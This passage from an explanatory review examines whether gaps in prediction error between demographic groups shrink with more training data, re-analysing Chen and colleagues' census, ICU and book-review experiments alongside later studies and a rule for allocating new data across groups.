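and exactly one positive n satisfies this equation. The difference therefore changes direction only once. A smooth curve has to turn at least once between any two points where it is zero, so three crossings would require two turns, and two crossings is the maximum.

Chen and colleagues give this argument in their appendix, with the curves 100/n² + 1 and 50/n as an example of two crossings. Those curves meet at roughly n = 2 and n = 48, but both are above 1 at those points, so they could not be error rates. A more realistic pair is 2n^(−0.5) + 0.10 for group A and 0.7n^(−0.25) + 0.05 for group B:

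| Examples per group | Group A error | Group B error | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.271 | A, by 0.029 |
| 256 | 0.225 | 0.225 | neither |
| 1,000 | 0.163 | 0.174 | B, by 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.120 | 0.120 | neither |
| 1,000,000 | 0.102 | 0.072 | A, by 0.030 |
| Unlimited | 0.100 | 0.050 | A, by 0.050 |

The curves can cross twice only if the group with the larger exponent also has the higher floor. That group has the higher error when n is small, because the term with the larger exponent dominates there, and again when n is large, because of its higher floor. In between, its error may fall below the other group's. If the group with the larger exponent has a lower or equal floor, the curves cross exactly once. With equal floors, the gap eventually shrinks toward zero after the crossing. Any of these crossings may occur at a training set size too small for the power law to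 hold or too large to reach in practice.

Real learning curves do cross at practical training-set sizes. The most convincing evidence in *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021), a literature review, is a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees on 36 datasets. The two methods' curves crossed on 15 of them, with logistic regression usually better on small training sets and trees better on large ones. Because these crossings are between two methods on the same people, they do not show how often the ranking of two groups reverses under a single method, but they do show that a ranking measured at one training-set size may not hold at another.

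### Where the power law comes from

To justify the assumption, Chen and colleagues cite two empirical studies and a 1993 theorem by Shun-ichi Amari. Amari analysed a method that picks at random among the models that fit all the training data. He measured its loss by cross entropy, which is higher when a model gives a lower probability to the outcome that occurred. According to Viering and Loog, he showed that for large n the expected loss is about d/n, where d is the number of adjustable parameters in the model. This is a power law with a scale of d, an exponent of 1 and a floor of zero.

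Amari and Murata then allowed for noise in the outcomes. For models fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard method, they found a loss of about H + d/(2n), where the floor H is the lowest loss that any prediction could achieve. If the model cannot represent the true relationship, the floor becomes the loss of its closest approximation, and an "effective" number of parameters replaces d. The floor then includes both noise and lasting bias, like the floor of the group learning curve.

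Suppose a developer trains a separate model of this kind for each group, with the same number of parameters in each. A group that supplies 10% of the data then has nine times the excess loss of a group that supplies 90%, compared with three times in example A. In general the ratio is 9^b, so a larger exponent b makes under-representation matter more, but it also makes the excess loss shrink faster as data accumulate.

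Amari's results concern cross entropy, and error rates may behave differently. For the zero-one loss, theorists have derived exponents of 0.5, 1 and 2 under different assumptions. Some of these exponents describe an upper bound on the error rather than the error itself, which can fall much faster than the bound or fluctuate below it.

The main empirical support came from deep learning. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured how the errors of neural networks fell with more data in machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. They found power laws in all four areas and noted that theory had not yet explained the exponents. According to Viering and Loog, the exponents ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 and depended mostly on the area, while the design of the network mainly affected the scale. Halving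 the excess error takes about seven times as much data with an exponent of 0.35, and about 20,000 times as much with an exponent of 0.07. With the smaller exponent, trying to close a gap in excess error by adding data would be hopeless in practice.

If the exponent depends on the task and not on the model, two groups for whom the task is equally complex might share an exponent, and their curves could then cross at most once. This is a guess, because Hestness and colleagues studied whole fields, such as speech recognition, and not groups of speakers. Viering and Loog also find the evidence weaker than it looks, because Hestness and colleagues did not compare the power law with any other formula or test how well it fitted, and the pattern appeared only when they retuned the network for each amount of data. They regard power laws as no more than a good candidate.

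### Exponential curves

The main alternative to a power law is the exponential curve, k × e^(−bn) + f. It falls much more abruptly because each additional batch of data of a given size removes the same fraction of the remaining excess over f, whereas under a power law it takes a doubling of the data to remove a constant fraction.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) uses a simple model to explain when a learning curve is exponential and when it is a power law. Suppose there are K kinds of case, and a learner gets a kind right once it has seen an example of it. If all kinds are equally common, the chance that a new case is of an unseen kind is about e^(−n/K) after n examples, so the curve is exponential. If a few kinds are common and a long tail of others is increasingly rare, there is always something rare left to learn, and the curve is a power law. According to the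 paper, exponential curves do occur in machine learning, but only under strong additional assumptions, such as a clear margin between the classes or a deliberate choice of training examples.

This account suggests how two groups could have different exponents. If one group's medical histories fall into a few common patterns and another's are spread over many rare ones, the second group's error should fall more slowly, even with equal numbers of examples. One curve might even be close to exponential while the other is a power law. The limit of two crossings would then not necessarily apply, because it holds for a pair of power laws.

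Experiments comparing the power law and the exponential are inconclusive. Viering and Loog describe several studies in which the power law fitted best, including one of decision trees in which it fitted best on 12 of 14 datasets. They also describe a study by Brumen and colleagues, who used C4.5, a decision-tree method, on 121 datasets. At least one formula fitted well on 86 of these. The exponential had the lowest error on 64 of the 86, and the power law with a floor on 13. Brumen and colleagues judged each formula only on the points used to fit it, so their results show which shape describes observed curves better, not which predicts better. In other experiments, neural networks gave exponential curves when the features were binary and power laws when they were continuous. Viering and Loog conclude that no single formula describes all learning curves.

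### Curves that do not fall steadily

Both formulas imply that more data always helps and that each further example helps less. Real learning curves can break either rule. Some show peaking, in which the error falls, climbs to a maximum and falls again. Others show dipping, in which the error reaches its lowest point at some finite size, then rises and never returns to that low. Viering and Loog explain that dipping requires a model that cannot represent the true relationship and a training procedure that minimizes something other than the error the developer measures. Both conditions are common. Logistic regression, for instance, does not minimize the zero-one loss directly.

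*LCDB 1.0* (Mohr, Viering and colleagues, 2023) assembled a database of learning curves for 20 methods on up to 246 datasets, and concluded that the large majority were mostly well-behaved. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) overturned that conclusion with a new database that covers 32 methods and 265 datasets and has four times as many training-set sizes per curve. It compared every pair of sizes on a curve, whereas the earlier analysis compared only neighbouring sizes and so missed slow deterioration. It found that about 15% of curves rose significantly somewhere or departed significantly from diminishing returns, almost twice the earlier estimate, though its test could have flagged up to 5% of curves by chance. On a more carefully selected set of 72 datasets, an earlier version of this analysis found that 11.1% of curves rose somewhere; 7.1% dipped and 4.4% peaked.

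The choice of method matters far more than the average:

| Method | Share of curves ill-behaved |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1.5% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| TabNet (a neural network for tables) | 74.3% |

Chen and colleagues relied mainly on random forests and logistic regression, whose rates of bad behaviour are about what chance alone could produce, so it was reasonable to assume that their models' error falls steadily. That assumption would be poor for linear discriminant analysis, whose error peaks when the number of training examples is about equal to the number of features. The simple neural network's error often peaked because the software divides the training data into batches, and at certain sizes the last batch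 contained only one or a few examples. Putting all features on a common scale largely removed these peaks, but it made no difference to linear discriminant analysis. Yan and colleagues used default settings throughout and left open whether tuning each method would remove more of the problem.

Peaking could make a gap grow for a while as data accumulate. Suppose a developer fits a separate linear discriminant with 100 features to each of two groups, which make up 10% and 90% of the training set. The majority's error would peak when the training set had about 110 examples in total, and the minority's when it had about 1,000. As the total approached 1,000, the minority's error would be rising while the majority's was falling.

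The figure of 15% also comes from curves for whole datasets, which may not show what happens to a small group. A dataset's overall error is the average of its groups' errors, weighted by group size. If the error of a group that makes up 10% of the population rises by 0.05 while everyone else's falls by 0.01, the overall error still falls, by 0.004. So the overall curve can be smooth even if some group's curve is not.

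### How well the formulas predict

A developer who is deciding whether to collect data needs a forecast beyond the sizes already measured. The usual approach is to train models on small subsets of the existing data, fit a formula to the resulting errors and extend it. In a comparison by Gu and colleagues that Viering and Loog cite, the power law with a floor gave the best forecasts overall, but it covered only two methods and eight datasets. Mohr and colleagues' much larger comparison favoured formulas with four adjustable numbers over the power law's three. The best, known as MMF4, rearranges to

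error = c + (a − c) × b / (b + n^d).

The error starts at a when there are no data and falls to a floor of c. For large n, the b in the denominator hardly matters, so the formula turns into a power law with exponent d. The winning formula is therefore compatible with Chen and colleagues' assumption that the power law holds from some size onwards. Perhaps it forecasts better because it also allows for a flatter start, when the model has had too little data to do much better than guess. Mohr and colleagues ask readers to treat the ranking with care because they had difficulty fitting the formulas.

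A formula whose curve always falls cannot fit a curve that rises. When Yan and colleagues fitted a power law with four parameters to their curves, the typical squared error was more than ten times as large for curves that rose at some point as for curves that never did.

Researchers have begun to forecast learning curves from other curves instead of fitting formulas. The method in *Learning Learning Curves* searches a database for curves that began like the new one and predicts from how they continued. It beat fitted formulas on a collection that included many irregular curves. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports a similar advantage over power laws, especially when only a small part of the curve is known, but its curves track a network's progress during training, not the effect of a larger training set. In medicine, *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*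 (2026) reports that forecasts from pilot data varied in accuracy and improved when similar data from elsewhere were added.

### Subtracting two fitted curves

A gap is harder to forecast than an error, because it is often a small difference between two uncertain numbers. The developer has to fit each group's error curve and subtract, rather than fit a formula to the gap itself. In example B, the gap falls to zero and then rises, which neither a power law nor an exponential can do.

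Suppose the developer in example B knows each group's exact error after training on 100, 400 and 1,600 examples per group. A power law and an exponential can each fit a group's three points exactly, but the two curves give different errors beyond 1,600 examples.

| | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured at 100 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Measured at 400 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
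| Measured at 1,600 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Power-law forecast, unlimited data | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Exponential forecast, unlimited data | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

If the error follows the exponential, both groups have nearly reached their floors, and the gap will stay at 0.03. If it follows the power law, more data would remove much of the remaining error, and group B will end up worse off. The forecast of which group ends up worse off therefore depends only on the choice of formula. Measuring the error at training set sizes of 200 and 800 would help decide between the formulas, since their predictions for group A differ there by about 0.02. Few datasets contain enough members of a small group to measure its error that precisely.

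Measurement errors can distort the forecast in a similar way even when the formula is right. With about 1,500 members of group A in the test set, the error measured at 1,600 training examples would have a standard error of 0.01. If the developer measured 0.17 instead of 0.18, the power law through the three points would have a floor of 0.036 instead of the true 0.08. A measurement of 0.19 would give a floor of 0.116. Group B's floor is 0.10, so the first forecast puts group A's floor 0.064 below group B's and the second puts it 0.016 above.

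Chen and colleagues acknowledge that floors are hard to estimate, because the excess error tends to dominate the curve at the training set sizes available in practice. They showed this in a simulation where the noise in each group was known, training models on 32 to about 131,000 examples. Curves extrapolated from the smaller sets did not recover the floors accurately.

Forecasts are more reliable when they extrapolate less far. In the same example, a measurement of 0.17 or 0.19 would change the forecast for 6,400 examples to 0.11 or 0.15, against a true value of 0.13. That range is half as wide as the range for unlimited data. A developer can test a forecast by fitting the curves without the largest training sets and checking whether they predict the gap at those sizes. Viering and Loog recommend this kind of check for any fitted learning curve.

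Forecasting the signed difference E_A − E_B is also better than forecasting the gap. If two groups have the same floor, their estimated floors will still differ by chance, and taking the absolute value makes every such difference positive. A small forecast gap for unlimited data is therefore weak evidence that any gap will remain, unless the developer repeats the procedure on resampled data and finds the same group worse off nearly every time.

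## What did the original experiments find?

Chen and colleagues predicted income from census records, deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, and book ratings from the text of reviews. They also ran a simulation in which they knew the amount of noise. To estimate the effect of more data, they trained models on increasingly large random subsets of their existing records and extended the learning curves beyond the size of the full dataset.

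In each of the three tasks, one model served all the groups, and the protected attribute was not among its features. In preliminary tests, separate models for each group made more errors on both groups, because each model had fewer examples to learn from. None of the experiments included a model with a fairness constraint, so they did not directly test the paper's argument that some methods for reducing discrimination may sacrifice accuracy unnecessarily.

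### Income in the Adult data

For the income task, Chen and colleagues trained a random forest on 80% of the 32,561 Adult records and tested it on the rest.

| | Men | Women | Group gap | Forecast gap, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.060 | 0.04 |
| False positive rate | 0.111 | 0.033 | 0.078 | 0.08 |

The forest missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men, but its overall error was higher for men. The paper gives the gap in zero-one loss as 0.085, with a 95% interval of ±0.069. Neither number fits the table well. With base rates of 30% for men and 10% for women, the rates in the table imply overall errors of about 0.19 and 0.07, a gap of 0.12. With a test set of about 6,500 people, the interval for that gap should be only about ±0.016. The interval for the gap in false negative rates comes to ±0.069, so the paper may have attached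 it to the wrong measure. If so, the overall gap is more certain than it looks, while the false negative gap of 0.060 could be due to chance, since only about 230 women in the test set earned more than $50,000.

The learning curves are steadier because they average over 50 random splits of the data. The gap in false negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. Chen and colleagues conclude that trading accuracy for fairness may be a mistake when the training set is small. Part of the fall in the gap may come from how they tuned the forest. They retuned the decision trees and logistic regression for each training-set size, but tuned the forest only once, on the whole dataset. Settings that suit 26,000 records may suit 1,000 badly and so inflate the errors with small training sets. This is less of a concern because they report similar results for the other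 two methods.

The forecasts are less encouraging than the 40% fall. With unlimited data, the fitted curves predict a false negative gap of 0.04, a third lower than on the full dataset, and a false positive gap of 0.08, compared with 0.078 on the full dataset. Chen and colleagues write in their conference poster that both gaps decrease as they add training data. That is true for the training set sizes they measured, but their curves predict no further fall in the false positive gap.

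To see how much of the remaining gap might be noise, Chen and colleagues estimated upper and lower bounds for each group, using three standard methods:

| Method | Noise, men | Noise, women |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | at most 0.29 | at most 0.13 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.001 to 0.040 | 0.001 to 0.027 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.07 |

All three upper bounds are higher for men. The nearest-neighbour ranges do not overlap, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that noise may contribute substantially to the gap. Those ranges imply that men's noise exceeds women's by 0.03 to 0.15, which could be anywhere from a quarter of the overall gap to all of it. But the methods give incompatible results. One puts men's noise at 0.040 or less and another puts it at 0.10 or more, and the two ranges for women conflict in the same way. The size of the difference therefore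 remains unknown, though its direction is plausible.

### Finding where the gap is largest

Chen and colleagues propose a way for a developer to decide which new features to record. The developer divides people into clusters and calculates each group's error within each cluster, then looks for features that would tell people apart in the clusters where the groups' errors differ most.

For the income data, Chen and colleagues formed clusters from one feature at a time. The gap between women's and men's false negative rates was largest among people in executive or managerial jobs, who made up 12% of the sample. The random forest missed 41.2% of the high-earning women in these jobs and 15.7% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54.3% of the women and 46.1% of the men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain male managers' salaries better than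 female managers', and that finer job categories could help, though they did not add any to test this.

These figures suggest a larger overall gap than the 0.060 in the first table. If 12% of the women were managers, the two rates for women would average about 0.51, compared with the published 0.448, while the rates for men would average close to the published 0.388. The gap would then be about 0.12. With so few high-earning women in the test set, chance could just about explain the difference. Chance may also have exaggerated the result for managers, since searching many clusters for the largest gap is more likely to pick out those where chance has widened it.

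### What later work on census data adds

The $50,000 income cut-off in the Adult data limits how far these findings generalize. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the dataset to a 1994 US census survey and rebuilt a slightly larger version with exact incomes. In 1994, an income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population but the 89th for women, so a classifier can be right about most women by predicting a low income. An ordinary logistic regression was right about 92.7% of women and 85% of people overall.

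So the higher error and noise estimates for men depend a lot on the income cut-off the dataset's creators chose. When Ding and colleagues varied the cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000, both the accuracy and the size of the disparities changed substantially. The 2018 income results are for predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, and a different cut-off could have given different gaps.

Ding and colleagues also built new prediction tasks from more recent census surveys. Their income task for 2018 has 1,664,500 records, about 50 times as many as Chen and colleagues used. They found that a larger dataset does not necessarily reduce the disparities between groups. This counts against a general expectation that gaps close with more data, although the two studies did not measure quite the same thing. One disparity that Ding and colleagues track is the difference between groups in how often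 the model predicts a high income. A perfectly accurate model would still show this difference if one group earned more, so it is not an error gap.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, provide a closer check, because they fitted group learning curves to the Adult data themselves. They also used a random forest, and their formula has an extra term for the total number of records, so that a group can benefit from data about the other group. For zero-one loss, they estimated these floors:

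| Features | Floor, men | Floor, women |
|---|---|---|
| Without sex, "husband" or "wife" | 0.16 | about 0 (standard deviation 0.05) |
| With them | 0.16 | 0.055 |

The estimated error floor is stable for men but not for women. In the version without sex, the part of women's error that depends on their own number of records has an exponent of 0.018, so halving it would take about 5 × 10^16 times as many records. Over any realistic range, a curve this flat looks the same as one that has already reached a floor a little above 0.05, so the estimate of a zero floor means very little. The version with a floor of 0.055 is more believable, and its gap with unlimited data is about 0.105. Its two floors also lie inside the nearest-neighbour ranges from 2018. This supports the view that most of the gap in overall error on this dataset would remain with unlimited data.

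Rolf and colleagues caution against reading such parameters literally, and cite the 2018 paper as a case where someone might want to do so. They recommend checking how the estimates change with the choice of subsets and comparing the power law with other formulas. Chen and colleagues give no margins of error for their forecasts of 0.04 and 0.08.

### Deaths in intensive care

The medical task used MIMIC-III, a database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. For 25,879 adults who had spent more than 48 hours in intensive care, Chen and colleagues used the notes staff wrote in the first 48 hours to predict who would die in hospital. The features were the frequencies of the 10,000 most common words, with less weight for words that appear in many notes. The researchers trained a logistic regression on half of the patients. Given one patient who died and one who survived,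 the model assigned the higher risk to the one who died 81% of the time.

The researchers measured error with a version of zero-one loss that uses the predicted probability. If a patient's predicted risk of death is 0.3, the error is 0.3 if the patient survives and 0.7 if the patient dies. Across five ethnic groups, average error ranged from about 0.16 for Hispanic patients to about 0.22 for patients recorded as "Other", and the differences were statistically significant. White patients made up 71% of the total but did not have the lowest error, so group size alone does not determine how accurate the model is for a group.

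This error measure rises with the death rate, and the groups with the highest and lowest errors also had the highest and lowest death rates, 18.4% for "Other" patients and 10.3% for Hispanic patients. If every patient's score were simply their group's death rate, the error would be 0.30 for "Other" patients and 0.18 for Hispanic patients. The false negative and false positive rates also suggest that death rates explain part of the difference in error, since most of their confidence intervals overlapped. Asian patients were the exception, with a high false positive rate and a low false negative rate. Death rates do not explain all of the difference, because Black and Hispanic patients had very different errors but almost the same death rates, 10.9% and 10.3%.

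Chen and colleagues published curves in which the error fell for every group as the training set grew, from about 0.27 on the smallest sets to about 0.19 on the largest. They describe the power laws as fitting well, but report only that "some pairwise differences" between groups decreased. The paper does not give a forecast gap for any of the ten pairs among the five groups. The curves show that more data improves predictions for every group, but they are much weaker evidence that it makes the groups' errors more equal.

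### Clusters of patients

Notes do not come with convenient categories like occupation, so Chen and colleagues built their clusters with a topic model. This is an algorithm that finds sets of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each note belongs to each set, or topic. They used 50 topics. A patient belongs partly to many topics, so the error rate for a group and a topic is a weighted average:

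error rate = (sum of the topic's shares for patients the model got wrong) / (sum of the topic's shares for all patients in the group).

For example, suppose a group has two patients, whose notes are 60% and 20% about cancer. If the model is wrong only about the first patient, the group's error rate for cancer is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

The table gives results for three of the five topics on which the groups' error rates varied most. The topic names are interpretations of each topic's most typical words.

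| Group | Patients | Died | Error, cancer | Error, lymphoma | Error, cardiac |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 583 | 14.2% | 21.6% | 34.3% | 5.4% |
| Black | 2,327 | 10.9% | 25.4% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 832 | 10.3% | 12.3% | 34.9% | 3.8% |
| Other | 3,761 | 18.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 20.4% |
| White | 18,377 | 13.4% | 18.5% | 26.0% | 10.0% |

For cancer, the error rates range from 12% to 30%. The ranking of the groups changes from topic to topic. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate for cancer but the highest for lymphoma, which is itself a cancer. Real differences in treatment or note-writing could cause this reversal, but so could small samples. A test set containing a fifth of the patients would include about 166 Hispanic patients, of whom about 17 died, and only some of their notes would be about lymphoma. Chen and colleagues averaged over 50 random splits, so the results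 do not depend on any single split, but they still depend on which 832 Hispanic patients the hospital happened to treat.

They then trained on larger and larger sets to see whether the errors for cancer patients would fall. More data did not reliably reduce the error for all groups, so they recommend recording more about cancer patients, such as laboratory results and a more detailed medical history. The error could also have levelled off because of bias that more data doesn't remove, in which case a more flexible model might help. They did not test either remedy on these patients.

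### What later work on hospital data adds

Later studies confirm that the accuracy of such predictions differs between groups of patients. *MIMIC-IF* (2021), a fairness study of the newer MIMIC-IV database, describes earlier work on MIMIC-III that found differences by gender and insurance type. It is less clear whether more data reduces these differences.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) returned to the question in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*. Chen was also the first author of the 2018 paper. They predicted deaths in hospital from diagnosis codes, procedures and laboratory measurements. They described the data as MIMIC-IV, but each of the five ethnic groups is within one patient of its size in the 2018 paper, so the patients appear to be the same ones rather than an independent sample. They also did not compare laboratory results with notes, so the study cannot show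 whether laboratory results help.

One experiment added 1,000 emergency patients to a training set of 1,000 of the same kind. Two of the paper's tables differ on which group had which change in accuracy, and only one labelling makes the groups' changes average out to the overall change, as they should. Under that labelling, accuracy rose by 2 percentage points for Hispanic patients and 0.8 for "Other" patients, barely changed for White patients, and fell by 0.4 for Black patients and 1.0 for Asian patients. A test set of 400 would contain about 14 Hispanic and 9 Asian patients. Even over five rounds of testing, changes of this size amount to a patient or two, so they neither support nor contradict the 2018 findings.

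The larger part of the study is a better test, because it uses different patients. It covers 12 American hospitals from the eICU database, each with more than 2,000 patient records. For each hospital, Tan and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 records and then added 1,000 more, either from the same hospital or from another one. More records from the same hospital generally improved accuracy, both overall and within ethnic groups. But at one hospital, accuracy for Black patients and for "Other" patients sometimes fell significantly, even when the new records came from the same hospital. Small numbers are a problem here too, since fewer than 2% of the patients at two of the hospitals were Black.

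The effect of adding records from elsewhere was much less predictable. Across all the combinations, the change in accuracy for Black patients averaged +4.2 percentage points for the best choice of added data, +0.6 for the median choice and −4.1 for the worst. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, had already found that combining health data from several sources can reduce overall accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served group. In *When More is Less* (2023), adding a second hospital's data made predictions worse for the worst-served group in 43% of cases, even though the researchers tested the model on patients from that second hospital.

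These results narrow the practical use of the 2018 paper but do not refute it. The paper recommends collecting new data from the same distribution as the old and assumes that this is often possible. Tan and colleagues point out that developers have usually already used all such data, so "more data" in medicine tends to mean data from another hospital.

### Book reviews

The third task was to predict the rating in a book review from its words. Chen and colleagues used 13,244 Goodreads reviews of books by the site's 100 most popular authors, and compared the prediction error for male and female authors. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. A random forest had a mean squared error of 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men, a gap of 0.136 with a 95% interval of ±0.048.

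When the researchers enlarged the whole training set, the errors for men's and women's books both fell, but the difference between them remained. The power laws they fitted to these errors level off at 0.0011 for men's books and 0.0013 for women's. Because these limits are almost equal, they concluded that the gap came more from bias and variance than from noise, which would mean that enough data could remove it.

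Floors this low are not believable. The ratings in this dataset have a variance of about 1.0, so the floors imply that the text of a review accounts for 99.9% of the variation. Suppose the wording of some reviews leaves four stars and five equally likely. The best prediction for those reviews is 4.5, and its squared error is always 0.25. Even if every other review were perfectly predictable, a floor of 0.0011 would mean that fewer than one review in 200 could be ambiguous in this way. Readers surely differ more than that in how many stars they attach to the same words.

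Rolf and colleagues trained logistic regression models on a larger set of Goodreads reviews, with 50,000 training reviews from each of two genres. They measured the average error in stars, without squaring it. They estimated a floor of 0.41 stars for history books. For fantasy, the estimate was about zero with a standard deviation of 0.72, so the data did not determine the floor. The near-zero floors of 2018 probably arose in the same way, because the errors were still falling at the largest training size and nothing in the formula kept the estimated floor at a realistic level. Even if two such floors are nearly equal, we can't infer anything from them about the noise in either group.

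In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues kept 1,939 reviews of men's books in the training set and varied only the number of reviews of women's books, increasing it from a tenth of that number to the same number. The error for women's books fell until it was far below the error for men's. They conclude that collecting more reviews of women's books might eliminate the gap.

The experiment shows that the mix of training data can reverse which group is worse off. It is weaker evidence about the effect of adding new data, because the original training set also had roughly 1,939 reviews of women's books. By the end, more than three-quarters of the reviews of men's books were missing and a linear regression had replaced the random forest. A direct test of the conclusion would have to keep all the reviews of men's books and add new reviews of women's books.

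### A simulation with known noise

Simulated data make it possible to check fitted floors against the truth. Chen and colleagues generated a feature X for two groups. In the larger group, with 70% of the people, X had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the smaller group, it had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The outcome was

Y = 2X² − 2X + 0.1 + εX²,

where ε is random. The factor X² makes outcomes less predictable for people with extreme values of X, who are more common in the smaller group. This is the noise scenario from the theory.

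The paper gives the true noise as 0.0003 in the larger group and 0.007 in the smaller one. These values require ε to have a standard deviation of about 0.01. The paper gives the standard deviation as 1, which would make the noise 3 and 73, so the 1 is presumably a misprint.

Chen and colleagues trained decision trees, random forests and ridge regression (a form of linear regression) 200 times at each of several training-set sizes. The extrapolated error floors did not match the known noise. For two of the methods, even a perfect extrapolation would not have matched it, because those methods keep some bias however much data they are trained on. Ridge regression fits a straight line, which cannot follow a curve in X², and the team limited the decision trees to four levels of questions.

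The test was severe because the noise in the larger group was about one forty-thousandth of the variance in outcomes, so a tiny error in the fitted curve could far exceed it. Floors as high as the 0.16 that Rolf and colleagues found for men in the Adult data should be easier to estimate. The book-review floors are more vulnerable to such errors because they are about a thousandth of the variance in ratings, and Chen and colleagues estimated them from fewer than 11,000 training examples, compared with up to 131,000 in the simulation.

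## From which group should new training data come?

A developer who can collect 10,000 new records has to decide which groups they should come from. Most of the 2018 experiments enlarged the training set without changing its mix of groups, so they offer little guidance. The best choice depends on whether the developer wants the fewest errors overall or the fewest in the worst-off group, and on how much records from one group improve the model's predictions for another.

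### What other groups' data contribute

The curve that Rolf and colleagues fitted to the Adult data has an extra term for the whole training set. In its simplest form, it is

E_g = k_g × n_g^(−p) + m_g × n^(−q) + f_g.

Here n is the number of records from all groups combined. Adding records from any group reduces the shared term, m_g × n^(−q), but only records from group g reduce the own-group term, k_g × n_g^(−p). In this version, all groups have the same exponents p and q.

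A linear model of pay shows where the two terms come from. Suppose that each feature, such as a year of experience, adds the same amount to pay in both groups, but the groups start from different levels, known as intercepts. Every record helps to estimate the effects of the features, but only group B's records reveal group B's intercept. If the developer fits the model by least squares, the expected squared error in group g is roughly

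noise × (1 + 1/n_g + d/n),

where d is the number of features. With 20 features and 10,000 records, of which 1,000 come from group B, estimating B's intercept adds 0.001 times the noise to B's error, and estimating the shared effects adds about 0.002 times the noise. Another 10,000 records from group A would halve the 0.002 but leave the 0.001 unchanged.

If the developer trains a separate model for each group, records from other groups contribute nothing to a group's model, and m_g is zero. If group membership makes no difference to the outcome and the model reflects this, k_g is zero and all allocations are equally good.

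### The allocation that minimizes average error

The average error over the population weights each group's error by the group's population share. When the total number of records is fixed, the allocation affects only the own-group terms. One more record from group g lowers the average error by about

p × (population share of g) × k_g × n_g^(−(p + 1)).

If this reduction were larger for one group than for another, the developer could lower the average by swapping a record from one group for a record from the other. At the best allocation, the reduction is therefore the same for every group, which requires n_g^(p + 1) to be proportional to the population share times k_g. Each group's share of the training set is then proportional to

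(population share × k_g)^(1/(p + 1)).

If a minority makes up 10% of the population and has the same scale k_g as the majority, its best share of the training set is 0.1^(2/3) / (0.1^(2/3) + 0.9^(2/3)), or about 19%, when the exponent is 0.5, and 25% when the exponent is 1. The minority counts for little in the average error, but each new minority record reduces the minority's own error more because there are so few. If the training set mirrored the population and the exponent were 0.5, one more minority record would lower the average error three times as much as one more majority record.

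The table shows the own-group part of the excess error for this minority and majority, with a scale of 1, an exponent of 0.5 and 10,000 records in total.

| Minority's share of the data | Minority's excess error | Majority's excess error | Group gap | Average excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0316 | 0.0105 | 0.021 | 0.0126 |
| 19% | 0.0229 | 0.0111 | 0.012 | 0.0123 |
| 31% | 0.0180 | 0.0120 | 0.006 | 0.0126 |
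| 50% | 0.0141 | 0.0141 | 0 | 0.0141 |

The average error is lowest when the minority makes up 19% of the training set, but the minority's excess error is then still about twice the majority's. The average changes very little between 10% and 31%, while the gap falls by almost three-quarters. A developer who cares about both could choose 31% and have no more errors overall than with a training set that mirrors the population. Closing the gap completely would raise the average excess error by about 12%.

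If the minority is harder to learn about, its best share of the training data is larger. If its scale were twice the majority's and the exponent were 0.5, that share would be 27%. It would drop below 10% only if the minority's scale were less than a third of the majority's. Rolf and colleagues proved that when there are several groups of equal scale, every group of average size or smaller should receive at least its population share. Some larger groups should too. For example, in a population divided 68%, 30%, 1% and 1%, with an exponent of 1, the 30% group should supply 35% of the data.

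The rule does not depend on the size of the training set, the shared term or the floors. If the groups have different exponents, however, the best allocation changes as the training set grows.

### Experiments on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five datasets, each with two groups.

| Dataset | Groups | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 (photographs) | animals, vehicles | moves by air or by land |
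| ISIC (skin images) | patients aged 55 and over, younger patients | malignant or benign |
| Goodreads (book reviews) | history, fantasy | star rating |
| Mooc (online courses) | students with at most secondary education, others | earns a certificate |
| Adult (census) | women, men | earns over $50,000 |

They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. Over the middle of the range, the average error barely changed, while the errors of the individual groups often changed considerably, as in the invented table above. The average error rose sharply only when one group was nearly absent. For the photographs, this happened when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set, and for the skin images, when older patients made up less than 20%.

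The fitted curves also suggest how much data from one group improves predictions for another. For book reviews, online courses and the census, the total number of records mattered more than the number from the group being predicted. Photographs of vehicles hardly improved predictions about animals, and vice versa. In the skin images, data on older patients seemed to improve predictions for younger patients, but not the other way round.

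These curves are better for describing overall trends than for estimating the numbers a developer would need for the allocation rule. The estimates changed with the smallest group size included in the fit and with the researchers' choice of subsets. The exponents also differed between groups, contrary to the rule's assumption that they are equal. For skin images, the own-group exponent was 0.20 for older patients and 0.13 for younger ones. When the researchers removed demographic features from the online-course data and retuned the model, the exponent for the less educated students rose from 0.14 to 1.0.

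### Can reweighting replace better data?

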